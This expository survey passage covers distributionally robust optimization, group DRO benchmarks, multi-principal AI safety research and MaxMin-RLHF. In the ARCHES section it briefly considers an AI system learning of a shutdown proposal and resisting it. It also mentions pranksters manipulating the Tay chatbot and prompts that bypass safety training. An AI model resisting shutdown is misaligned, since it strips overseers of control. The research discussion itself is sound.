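The radius $r$ must be large enough for the ball to contain every group. If a group supplies a share $\alpha$ of the data, no kind of example can be more than $1/\alpha$ times as common in the group as in the whole dataset, because the group alone would then contain more such examples than the dataset does. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that with a radius of $(1/\alpha-1)^2$, the worst-case loss over the ball is at least as high as the group's own loss. For $\alpha=0.2$, the ratio is at most 5 and the radius is $(5-1)^2=16$. By making the worst-case loss small, a developer therefore limits the loss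 of every group with at least that share, without knowing who is in it.

The radius is larger than necessary. The squared difference is 16 only where the ratio is 5, and its average over the data is at most $1/\alpha-1$, which is 4 here. For a group that makes up 1% of the data, the formula gives a radius of 9,801, although 99 would be enough. A larger ball contains more distributions that match no real group, and the developer has to guard against those too.

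In practice the developer doesn't search through distributions. An equivalent form of the problem has a threshold $\eta$, and training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\max(\ell(\theta;z)-\eta,\,0)^2\big].$$

Examples with a loss below $\eta$ contribute nothing, and large losses count disproportionately. With $\eta=1$, an example with a loss of 3 adds four times as much as one with a loss of 2. The developer can tune $\eta$ like any other training setting.

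The bound is close to the true worst group loss when the members of each group have similar losses. It is loose when a group with a low average loss includes a few people with very high losses, because training then concentrates on them. Mislabeled or malicious data cause the same problem because they have high losses. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether any algorithm can protect unknown groups and also resist such outliers. They considered their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, where the groups it implicitly protects may differ from those that have historically faced discrimination.

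Later tests confirmed the difficulty. *Contextures* (2025) compared ordinary training with two forms of DRO without group labels on the COMPAS data, one of them based on the chi-square distance. Both had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ordinary training, and their results fluctuated strongly during training. A variant designed to resist outliers did better. On an income-prediction task in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), worst-group accuracy was 8% with ordinary training, 3% with DRO without group labels and 56% with group DRO. Preference data have the same ambiguity, because a careless annotator and one with unusual tastes both produce comparisons with high losses.

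### The autocomplete experiment

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested their method with people. They built five training sets of 366,361 tweets each from a collection that earlier researchers had sorted by estimated dialect, African-American English or Standard American English. The share of tweets in African-American English was 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90%. For each share, they trained one autocomplete system in the ordinary way and one with DRO.

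Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each received ten tweets in one of the dialects and retyped them on a web keyboard with one of the systems. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. Fifty workers tested each combination of system and dialect, 1,000 in total. A live service would have been too expensive, so Hashimoto and colleagues used these answers to estimate satisfaction and retention for every possible mix of users and simulated how the user base would change.

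In the simulation, DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, while both figures fell slightly for the majority. The minority ended up more satisfied than the majority, although the method is designed only to limit the highest loss. The workers' comments suggested that they valued correct completions of slang more than those of common words, a preference the training loss did not reflect.

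The experiment is evidence that the training objective affects people's experience of a system, but the workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they typed, and nobody actually left. The gain also came from a task in which every tweet has a right completion. People who type in different dialects can all get what they want if the system can tell their dialect from the preceding words, unlike the users who want −1 or 1.

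### Ruling out implausible groups

A year later, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* that protecting every possible group was too pessimistic for text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts text better. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on other Yelp reviews. When they added news until reviews were only 10% of the training text, perplexity on reviews rose to 43.

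DRO over arbitrary sets of sentences performed much worse, with a perplexity above 80, because the worst set can consist entirely of garbled sentences. Oren and colleagues therefore sorted the sentences into ten topics with a clustering algorithm, considered only changes in the mix of topics, and capped each topic's weight at $1/\alpha$ times its share of the data. Suppose $\alpha=0.2$ and three topics supply 10%, 20% and 70% of the text, with losses of 60, 40 and 30. The topic with the highest loss gets five times its share, which is half of the weight. The topic with a loss of 40 gets the other half, and the largest topic gets none.

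News is harder to predict than restaurant reviews, so its loss stays high even under a good model, and training on raw losses concentrated almost entirely on news. Oren and colleagues therefore also subtracted from each topic's loss an estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach on that topic. The difference is the topic's regret. In preference data, the same subtraction would help with an annotator group whose loss stays high only because its members disagree with one another.

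Training with topics and baselines lowered perplexity on Yelp reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training text.

### How group DRO updates its weights

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, assumed that every training example has a group label. Their uncertainty set consists of all mixtures of the $m$ groups, without a cap, and their objective is

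$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta)\;=\;\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss of group $g$ and the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to one. The two sides are equal because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. If three groups have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, no mixture has a loss above 0.9, and the mixture with all its weight on the third group reaches it. Group DRO is therefore minimax group fairness with the training loss in place of the error rate. It has no baseline like the one in Oren and colleagues' method, so a group that is hard to predict can hold most of the weight.

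The algorithm starts with a weight for each group and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw an example from it.
2. Compute the current model's loss $\ell$ on that example.
3. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Change the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the example, with a step proportional to the group's new weight.

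If two groups have equal weight, the step size is 0.1 and the chosen group's loss is 2, that group's weight is multiplied by 1.22 and becomes 0.55 after rescaling. If its losses stay higher than the other group's, its weight keeps growing and its examples change the model more. When its loss falls below the other group's, its weight shrinks.

Oren and colleagues had instead reassigned the weights at every step to the topics with the highest past losses, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. The gradual update adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the expected error after $T$ steps shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, so halving it takes about four times as many steps. The bound also grows slightly faster than the number of groups. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the evidence that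 the method works for them is experimental. Diana and colleagues' algorithm for minimax fairness raises weights by the same exponential rule but fits a new model in every round. In 2024, Ramesh and colleagues applied the rule to preference data.

For convex losses, some fixed set of weights makes ordinary weighted training produce the group DRO solution, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points in which the group DRO solution has a largest loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a largest loss of 1.

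### Why the method fails when a network fits all its data

Sagawa and colleagues wanted to stop models from relying on misleading cues, so they chose groups for which the cue suggests the wrong answer. They made the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. In it, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognize blond hair, and blond men make up 1,387 of 162,770 images. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction, but in the smallest group, which has 1,521 examples, the sentence contains such a word and does follow.

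A large network can memorize its training set, which brings every group's training loss close to zero. The model is then already near the optimum for both average loss and largest group loss, so reweighting can improve very little. The errors appear only on new data. Group DRO therefore needs regularization to prevent the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues used a strong penalty on large parameters or stopped training early. The table gives test accuracy in the worst group, with ordinary training before the slash and group DRO after it.

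| Dataset | Standard settings | Strong penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% / 76.9% | 21.3% / 84.6% | 6.7% / 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% / 41.1% | 37.8% / 86.7% | 25.0% / 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% / 66.4% | no gain | 66.0% / 77.7% |

On CelebA, group DRO and ordinary training both classified nearly all training images correctly under standard settings and had the same worst-group accuracy on new images. With early stopping, group DRO reached 88.3% accuracy on the worst group, and its average accuracy was 91.8%, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training. Regularization without group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy on both image datasets. A network that can't fit every training example has to make some errors, and ordinary training puts them in the small groups, where they have little effect on the average.

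Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test data. On Waterbirds with a strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 examples and 0.03 for a group of 3,498. The correction raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. With a larger $C$, the small groups did better and the large ones did worse.

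The comparison with early stopping overstates the advantage of group DRO, because nobody would choose those settings for ordinary training. When Sagawa and colleagues picked the best settings for each method, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 47.8% for ordinary training, 83.3% for a method that samples every group equally, and 88.9% for group DRO. Equal sampling also achieved nearly nine tenths of group DRO's gain over ordinary training on Waterbirds, but on MultiNLI it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

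A model cannot reach zero loss when annotators give opposite answers to the same comparison. But in a dataset like OpenAI's, most comparisons have only one annotator. A large enough model can memorize these even if the groups disagree, so group DRO may need the same precautions on preference data.

### Whether balanced data do as well

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues compared group DRO with simpler methods on the same three datasets and on CivilComments, a set of online comments that a model classifies as toxic or not. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. The figures are worst-group test accuracies in percent.

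| Training method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Sampling all groups equally | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Cutting all groups to the smallest size | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. Without that dataset, cutting the groups to equal size is slightly better on average. It was also about seven times faster per pass through the data. On MultiNLI, equalizing the groups leaves only about 4% of the examples, and Idrissi and colleagues suspect that removing so much data hurts more than it helps when the misleading cue affects few sentences. Ordinary training also did far better here than in the earlier study, scoring 79.7% on CelebA instead of 47.8%, which suggests that part of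 group DRO's original advantage came from a weak baseline.

Group labels mattered most for choosing among trained models. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points. The best method that trained without group labels, but still used them to choose the model, was only 4.3 points behind group DRO.

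Later work partly explains why balancing succeeds and shows how fragile it is. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data from large groups can lower the worst group's error when extreme values are common in the data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA depends strongly on whether developers balance by discarding, repeating or reweighting examples, while average accuracy hardly changes. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that well-tuned ordinary training often matched or beat specialized methods, and that no method was best on every dataset.

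These benchmarks have a correct label for every example, so a model that learned the task properly would serve every group. They are weak evidence about groups that want different answers, for which balancing and group DRO can give different results. In the earlier example, users want either −1 or 1. If the data contain three groups and two of them want −1, equal group weights give an answer of −1/3, with a loss of 0.44 for those two groups and 1.78 for the third. Group DRO gives half the weight to the third group and produces an answer of 0, with a loss of 1 for everyone. If the developer split the −1 side into ten groups, the balanced answer would move closer to −1, and the group DRO answer would stay at 0.

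Researchers have continued to build on group DRO despite the doubts. *CTC-DRO* (2025) adapts it to speech recognition, where the groups are languages. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) uses it for patients who have had different combinations of medical tests. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by how often the current model solves them, so the groups change during training and nobody has to label them in advance.

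### Wrong labels and wrong groups

People may decline to state their religion or sexual orientation, and companies sometimes guess a user's group from a postal code. In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of enforcing a fairness criterion on such unreliable labels. They proved that the violation in a true group is at most the total variation distance between the distributions of people in the group and people with its label. If the errors leave the group's size unchanged, this distance is at most the fraction of members with a wrong label. With 10% wrong labels, a group's rate could then miss its target by up to 10 percentage points.

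The condition on size often fails for small groups. Suppose 10% of people belong to a minority and random errors flip 10% of all group labels. Then 9% of the population are minority members labeled correctly and another 9% are majority members mislabeled as minority, so half of the people the developer tries to protect belong to the majority.

Wang and colleagues tested two remedies. One applies DRO to each group and protects every population within the given distance of the labeled one. The other estimates each person's probability of belonging to each group, using a small dataset with both true and noisy labels. They randomly changed between 10% and 50% of the group labels in the Adult income data and in records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. Models trained as if the noisy labels were correct violated the criteria more as the noise increased. Both remedies satisfied the criteria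 on average at every noise level, but they made more prediction errors, and DRO generally made the most. The tests used equal opportunity and equalized odds as criteria, so they do not measure group DRO directly, but the bound also covers a group's average loss if the loss on each example is between 0 and 1.

Even accurate group labels can mark the wrong groups for correcting a model's bias. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that diagnosed chest X-rays more accurately for one sex. Balancing the data by sex did not help. Researchers later found that the model relied on chest drains and ECG wires, which were not equally common in men's and women's images. The accuracy gap disappeared when they balanced the test data for these objects.

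Alloula and colleagues reproduced this structure in four image and text datasets, where a misleading cue matched the label in 95% of one group's examples and 80% of the other's. They trained 306 models with group DRO and three other methods under many groupings. Some groupings did much better than ordinary training, and others did worse. They concluded that a gap between two groups does not by itself justify training on those groups, and that a different grouping sometimes closes the gap better. By the same reasoning, if a reward model predicts older annotators' choices poorly, the cause may be a difference in religion or language, and reweighting by age may not help.

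Training with imperfect groups can still improve worst-group accuracy if the groups capture most of what causes the errors. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA test with "wearing lipstick" in place of sex and added four irrelevant traits, such as glasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy across the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

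Very small groups remain difficult even with correct labels. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, argue that earlier tests were too easy because minority groups often had hundreds of training examples and plenty more for validation. They built datasets of 1,000 images in which each minority group had eight training examples and two validation examples. Methods that use explanations of a model's predictions to find and correct misleading cues generally did better than group DRO and a balancing method. With two validation examples, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and they found that this made the choice of model and settings unreliable. A developer with only a few comparisons from a minority of annotators would also struggle to tell whether group DRO had helped that minority.

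## Safety research on one AI serving many people, 2017–2023

Fairness researchers studied the people whom a system classifies or serves. Between 2017 and 2023, researchers concerned with the dangers of very powerful AI also studied the people in charge of a system, and asked what it should do when several of them share it. A principal, in their terms, is a person or body on whose behalf the system acts. Much of their work was on the terms under which rivals would agree to share a system, and on how to get honest information from people who want different things. They also mentioned the rule of helping the worst-off principal, but mostly did not adopt it.

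### Two owners who disagree about the facts

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, imagined two nations deciding whether to deploy one extremely powerful AI system together. If they cannot agree on what it should do, they may each build their own, and the resulting race would leave both less time to make their systems safe. Critch therefore wanted to make a shared system attractive to both sides. On this view, whose values a shared system should serve matters only if the parties choose to build one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch worked, announced the paper in *New paper* (2017) as a result in the theory of conflict resolution.

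Critch assumed that the principals would want a Pareto-optimal policy, under which neither can gain unless the other loses. Harsanyi, the economist who argued against maximin, had proved that when principals have the same beliefs, every such policy maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights. The principals then only have to negotiate the weights. Critch proved that fixed weights are not enough when the principals make different predictions.

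In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) give the example of Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake. A whole cake is worth 30 to each of them, half a cake 20 and no cake 0. Neither cares about the color, but Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects | Result if the cake is red |
|---|---|---|---|
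| Always split the cake | 20 | 20 | 20 each |
| Red cake to Alice, green cake to Bob | 27 | 27 | Alice 30, Bob 0 |
| Always give Alice the cake | 30 | 0 | Alice 30, Bob 0 |

Both prefer the second policy to the first, because each expects to win the bet. A robot with fixed weights cannot give both of them an expected 27. If each person's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake. If one person's weight is above two thirds, the robot gives that person the whole cake, whatever its color.

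In general, a Pareto-optimal policy must choose the action $a$ that maximizes

$$\sum_j w_j\; P_j(\text{observations so far})\;\mathbb{E}_j\big[U_j\mid \text{history},a\big].$$

Here $w_j$ is principal $j$'s starting weight, $P_j$ is the probability that $j$'s beliefs gave to everything the system has observed, and $\mathbb{E}_j[U_j]$ is $j$'s expected utility under those beliefs. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90% of the total weight and gets the whole cake. Smaller disagreements compound over time. If Alice gives each of ten independent events a probability of 60%, Bob gives each 40%, and all ten happen, Alice's weight ends up about 58 times Bob's.

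Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent that follows this rule. It plans as if a hidden coin flip had decided at the start whether Alice's or Bob's beliefs and utilities are correct. The starting weights are the coin's odds. As the agent makes observations, it updates the odds by Bayes' rule and uses the updated odds as the new weights. A planning method for one uncertain decision-maker can therefore serve two principals.

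The theorem allows a principal to end up with nothing. Always giving Alice the cake is also Pareto-optimal, and the theorem provides no way to judge which starting weights are fair. A max-min objective applied to what each person expects beforehand would favor the bet, because no policy lets both expect more than 27. If the objective were applied to what they actually receive, it would favor splitting the cake, because the bet always leaves one of them with nothing. Someone who thought red and green equally likely would value the bet at only 15 for each person, less than the 20 from splitting.

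Bargaining also protects only groups that can refuse a bad offer. A nation that could build its own system can do so, but a minority of annotators or users usually has no comparable alternative.

### A research agenda for shared control

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, included shared control in an agenda of 29 research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction. They classify the delegation of tasks to AI systems by the number of human stakeholders, then the number of systems. In single/single delegation, one person or one united institution relies on one system. In multi/single delegation, several stakeholders rely on one system. Single/multi and multi/multi delegation involve several systems.

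Most technical work on catastrophic risk had dealt with single/single delegation. Critch and Krueger expect that case to be short-lived because, once one person can reliably direct a powerful system, outsiders will want some control over it, its creators may disagree about how to use it, and other groups will buy or copy it.

Critch and Krueger give several reasons why sharing control of an AI system could reduce the risk of extinction. Competitors have less reason to race if they can share one system. A company or state might accept a danger to the whole world for the sake of its own goals, but a second group with different goals has less reason to accept it. Countries might also fail to build systems for detecting global dangers because they cannot agree on who would run them. These arguments don't require a theory of fair compromise. Critch and Krueger point out that almost everyone agrees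 extinction would be bad, even though people disagree about what it would mean to align AI with all of humanity.

Their chapter on multi/single delegation mostly imagines a committee in charge of a powerful system. It has five research directions:

- keeping the committee's discussions private from the system;
- modeling how the committee reaches decisions;
- helping members settle disagreements about facts;
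- finding plans that members can accept even if they still disagree;
- giving each stakeholder some control over whether the system runs.

Critch and Krueger suggest finding acceptable plans by weighting the members' reward functions, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and by using the results of Critch and Russell when the members' beliefs differ. None of the five directions gives priority to the member who would do worst under a plan. The last direction comes closest to protecting a minority, because some systems might let any single stakeholder order a shutdown. A small stakeholder's veto would then be as strong as a large one's, whatever their weights. But a veto can only stop the system, not make it serve the stakeholder better. Critch and Krueger would also restrict this power to highly secure and trustworthy institutions, since anyone who held it could threaten a society that depended on the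 system.

ARCHES also borrows from fairness research to protect the people who oversee an AI system. A committee member may hesitate to propose a shutdown if the system could find out and resist. Critch and Krueger suggest requiring the system to behave as if it did not have such private information, even when it does. They note that this is mathematically similar to preventing discrimination, and cite work that includes Hardt, Price and Srebro's equalized odds, which can be used to protect loan applicants.

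### How Critch rated fairness and social choice

Later in 2020, Critch rated ten research areas in a post titled *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. Critch described the scores as entirely subjective. The table shows five of the areas, with scores out of 10.

| Research area | Delegation | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
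|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Fairness in machine learning | Multi/single | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch gave preference learning, which includes RLHF, a helpfulness score that tied for his lowest. MaxMin-RLHF and Group Robust Preference Optimization later combined preference learning with ideas from areas he rated much higher.

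Critch valued fairness research mainly for its effects on researchers and institutions. It makes computer scientists think about how to encode a value that serves society as a whole, and it may work against the concentration of power. It also shows that companies can meet a public demand such as "AI should be fair", which makes it harder for them to dismiss regulation as technically impossible. Critch noted that most fairness research had not been done with extinction in mind, and hoped that more people concerned about extinction would join the field.

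Computational social choice develops algorithms that turn individual preferences into group decisions. Critch expected AI to make the economy too fast and complex for people to monitor, so that algorithms would have to hold other algorithms to account. People would first need to agree on the principles these algorithms should enforce. Critch thought it would be a terrible idea to leave this to future AI systems, because people would be less able to judge whether the systems' answers were reasonable. Critch considered single/single alignment a useful first step but inadequate for preventing extinction. One could object that it is the main task, because assistants loyal to their users would negotiate the principles for them. The post recommends both fields without endorsing a particular welfare function.

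### Getting honest answers from several people

In an assistance game, a robot acts for a person whose preferences it doesn't know and has to learn from the person's behavior. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extended the model to $N$ people with different reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_N$. The robot then needs a welfare function, and they give two examples:

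$$W_U=\sum_{h=1}^{N}R_h\qquad\text{and}\qquad W_E=\min_h R_h .$$

$W_E$ is the max-min objective, applied to individuals instead of groups. Fickinger and colleagues call it the egalitarian criterion and cite earlier work on sequential decisions by several agents and on sharing capacity in communication networks. They then have the robot maximize the sum. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), a second paper from the same year, also gives both formulas and adopts the sum. Both papers stated the max-min objective four years before MaxMin-RLHF but did not develop it.

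Adding up people's rewards requires a common scale. In one of their models, Fickinger and colleagues assume that each person's rewards for all the options add up to one. That assumption would have odd effects under a max-min objective. Suppose one person values three options at 0.60, 0.40 and 0, and a second person, who hardly cares which is chosen, values them at 0.32, 0.34 and 0.34. Maximizing the sum selects the first option. Maximizing the lowest reward selects the second, which lowers the first person's reward by 0.20 and raises the second person's by 0.02. The second person counts as worse off only because of how the scale was set.

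Both papers are mainly about strategic behavior. Suppose a household robot watches two people and copies the average share of time they spend cleaning. One wants it to clean 20% of the time and the other 60%, so if both demonstrate honestly, it cleans 40% of the time. If the second person cleans all the time while the robot is watching, the average rises to 60%, which is what that person wants. Fickinger and colleagues showed that for a widely used method of learning from demonstrations, a person can efficiently compute the exaggeration that benefits them most. They compare this to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. In less than a day, pranksters taught it to make racist comments by sending it many extreme messages.

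A better algorithm cannot solve the problem in general. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that if everyone always has an honest best strategy, the procedure must restrict the outcome to two options, let one person choose, or pick at random among procedures of these kinds. The theorem applies when people care only about what the robot does afterwards.

Fickinger and colleagues avoid this limit by making the demonstrations matter to the people who give them. Each person then maximizes

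$$\beta R_i(\text{own demonstration})+\mathbb{E}\,R_i(\text{robot's behavior}),$$

where $\beta$ is the importance of the demonstration itself. Suppose the choice has a single step and rewards are whole numbers from 0 to $M$. A dishonest demonstration then costs at least $\beta$, while the robot's response can improve by at most $M$, so honesty is best if $\beta$ is greater than $M$. Smaller values of $\beta$ also help. In a vote among three options by three people, one third of the possible preferences are open to manipulation when $\beta=0$, and one ninth when $\beta=1$.

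Paid annotators who compare chatbot answers are close to $\beta=0$, because their labels have no direct effect on their lives. If they want to influence the model, they lose little by exaggerating. A max-min objective could add another incentive to exaggerate, since it gives more weight to a group that appears worse off.

Even honest people may reveal too little about their preferences. In the first section's example of three answers, the majority's favorite is A, the minority's is B, and both groups value the compromise C at 0.6. A robot that sees only people's first choices never learns that both groups value C. Fickinger and colleagues proved that with several people, a robot that learns only from such choices can keep losing welfare at every step, a problem that does not arise with one person. They proposed that the robot carry out a person's choice only if that person has not made it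 before, which leads people to reveal their second and third choices too. With $M$ options, the best total welfare is then at most on the order of $\sqrt{M\log M}$ times what the robot achieves. This bound limits the loss in total welfare but does not restrict how that loss is distributed.

### Principles that people could accept as fair

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, approached the problem through political philosophy. Gabriel considered whether AI could follow values that people with different worldviews already share, but concluded that talk of such a consensus may be premature. Another approach is to ask what principles people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance if it also hid their own moral beliefs. Because nobody could tailor the principles to their own advantage, the result should not unduly favor anyone.

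Gabriel suggested that people behind the veil of ignorance would probably choose different principles for different technologies, and some that apply widely. They might also choose principles for how advanced AI should distribute benefits. This comes closer to a worst-off rule than Pareto efficiency does. But Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what people behind the veil would choose, so the veil alone is not enough to choose between the difference principle and average welfare. The veil is also a way to choose principles for a society, and someone would still have to turn those principles into a training objective.

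### Consensus statements from a language model

Researchers at DeepMind applied welfare functions to large language models. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write statements that a small group with differing opinions could agree on. Participants wrote their opinions on a moral or political question, the model proposed consensus statements, and participants rated how much they agreed with each. The researchers used these ratings to fine-tune the model on highly rated statements and to train a reward model.

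This reward model predicts how much a particular person will agree with a statement, given that person's written opinion. The system generates several candidate statements, predicts how much each group member will agree with each one, and combines the predictions with a welfare function. It then shows the group the highest-ranked candidate. Standard RLHF combines people's preferences inside the reward model, but here the developer can see and choose the rule for combining them.

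The main version maximized average agreement. Participants preferred its statements to a prompted language model's more than 70% of the time, and to the best opinion written by a group member more than 65% of the time. The preference over other models held for both more and less divisive questions. When Bakker and colleagues secretly left some members' opinions out of the input, those members were more likely to disagree with the result. A group with no annotators could likewise be more likely to disagree with a model's output.

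Bakker and colleagues also compared welfare functions ranging from the average to the Rawlsian minimum and found no reliable difference in average or minimum agreement. This is weak evidence about max-min training in general, because the choice of welfare function matters only if the candidates include a real trade-off, such as one statement that three people would rate 7, 7 and 3 and another that all three would rate 5. A model trained to find common ground may rarely produce such a pair, and an imperfect reward model may fail to detect the trade-off.

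### One reward for a diverse society

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one reward function cannot represent a diverse society. They pointed out that standard methods treat differences between annotators as noise, so the majority's view may prevail and underrepresented groups may lose out. They classed this as a fundamental limitation, one that developers cannot fully solve within RLHF. The 2024 papers address the same concern, but Casper, Davies and colleagues did not make the worst-off group's reward the training objective.

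Pooled training ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that voters can manipulate. Siththaranjan and colleagues concluded that annotators therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences. As an example, suppose the majority supplies 55% of the comparisons among the three answers from the first section, and everyone always picks the answer worth more to them. The table gives the average share of comparisons that each answer wins.

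| Behavior of the annotators | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | A |
| Minority claims to prefer C to B | 0.55 | 0.225 | 0.725 | C |
| Majority also claims to prefer B to C | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | A |

The minority raises its own value from 0 to 0.6 by pretending to like the compromise best. The majority can undo this by pretending to like the compromise least. Training on pooled comparisons may therefore reward the group that better understands how the system uses its answers.

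Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of one score. A wide range can reveal that annotators disagree or judge by different standards. To guard against bad outcomes, the developer can then choose responses by a low percentile of the scores instead of the average. When they tested this on a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, it made models less vulnerable to prompts designed to bypass their safety training. The method resembles the form of DRO that also needs no group labels, and its low scores may not come from a disadvantaged group.

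A low percentile also depends on where each person's scale begins. In the earlier Pell Grant example, 80% of users lose 0.1 from reading about the grant and 20% gain 1. If every user's score without the information is 0, the tenth percentile is 0 without it and −0.1 with it, so the chatbot leaves it out. If low-income students instead start at −1, because they are missing something they need, the tenth percentile is −1 without the information and −0.1 with it, so the chatbot includes it. Every user would make the same choice in every comparison under both versions. The lowest group reward changes in the same way, so a max-min objective also leads to opposite decisions in the two versions.

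## MaxMin-RLHF: raising the reward of the worst-off group, February 2024

In 2020, Fickinger and colleagues wrote down the max-min objective but had their robot maximize the sum of rewards. Chakraborty and colleagues used max-min to train a language model in MaxMin-RLHF, which they released in February 2024 and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. The method sorts annotators into groups by their choices, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the policy for whichever group currently has the lowest reward. To justify the method, they set out to prove that a single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons must fail any group with distinctive preferences. The first version of the proof contained an error, which they corrected in December 2024.

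### Measuring how much two groups disagree

Chakraborty and colleagues define the diversity between two groups as the total variation distance between their preferences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_i,p_j)=\tfrac12\sum_{z}\,\lvert p_i(z)-p_j(z)\rvert ,$$

where $z$ runs over the possible outcomes of a comparison. With two answers, the distance is the difference between the groups' probabilities of choosing the first one. If the majority chooses it with probability 0.9 and the minority with probability 0.1, as in the first section's example, the distance is 0.8. It is 0 for groups with the same preferences and 1 for groups that always make opposite choices.

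The proof assumes that rewards are linear, $r_\phi(x,y)=\langle\phi,\psi(x,y)\rangle$. The vector $\psi$ describes the response in numbers, its length is at most $D$, and $\phi$ sets how much each of those numbers counts. Let $\phi^*$ be the parameters fitted to the pooled data and $\phi_u^*$ the parameters that fit group $u$ alone. A small change in $\phi$ can change the choice probabilities only a little, so if the group's preferences $p_u$ are far from the pooled preferences $p$, the parameters must also differ:

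$$\lVert\phi^*-\phi_u^*\rVert\;\ge\;\frac{1}{2D}\,\mathrm{TV}(p_u,p).$$

This step also assumes that the pooled reward reproduces $p$ exactly. With three or more answers, one set of rewards generally can't do that.

### The error in the first proof

The first version went on to replace the distance from the pool with an average of the distances between groups, weighted by their shares $\eta_k$ of the data:

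$$\mathrm{TV}(p_u,p)=\sum_k \eta_k\,\mathrm{TV}(p_u,p_k).$$

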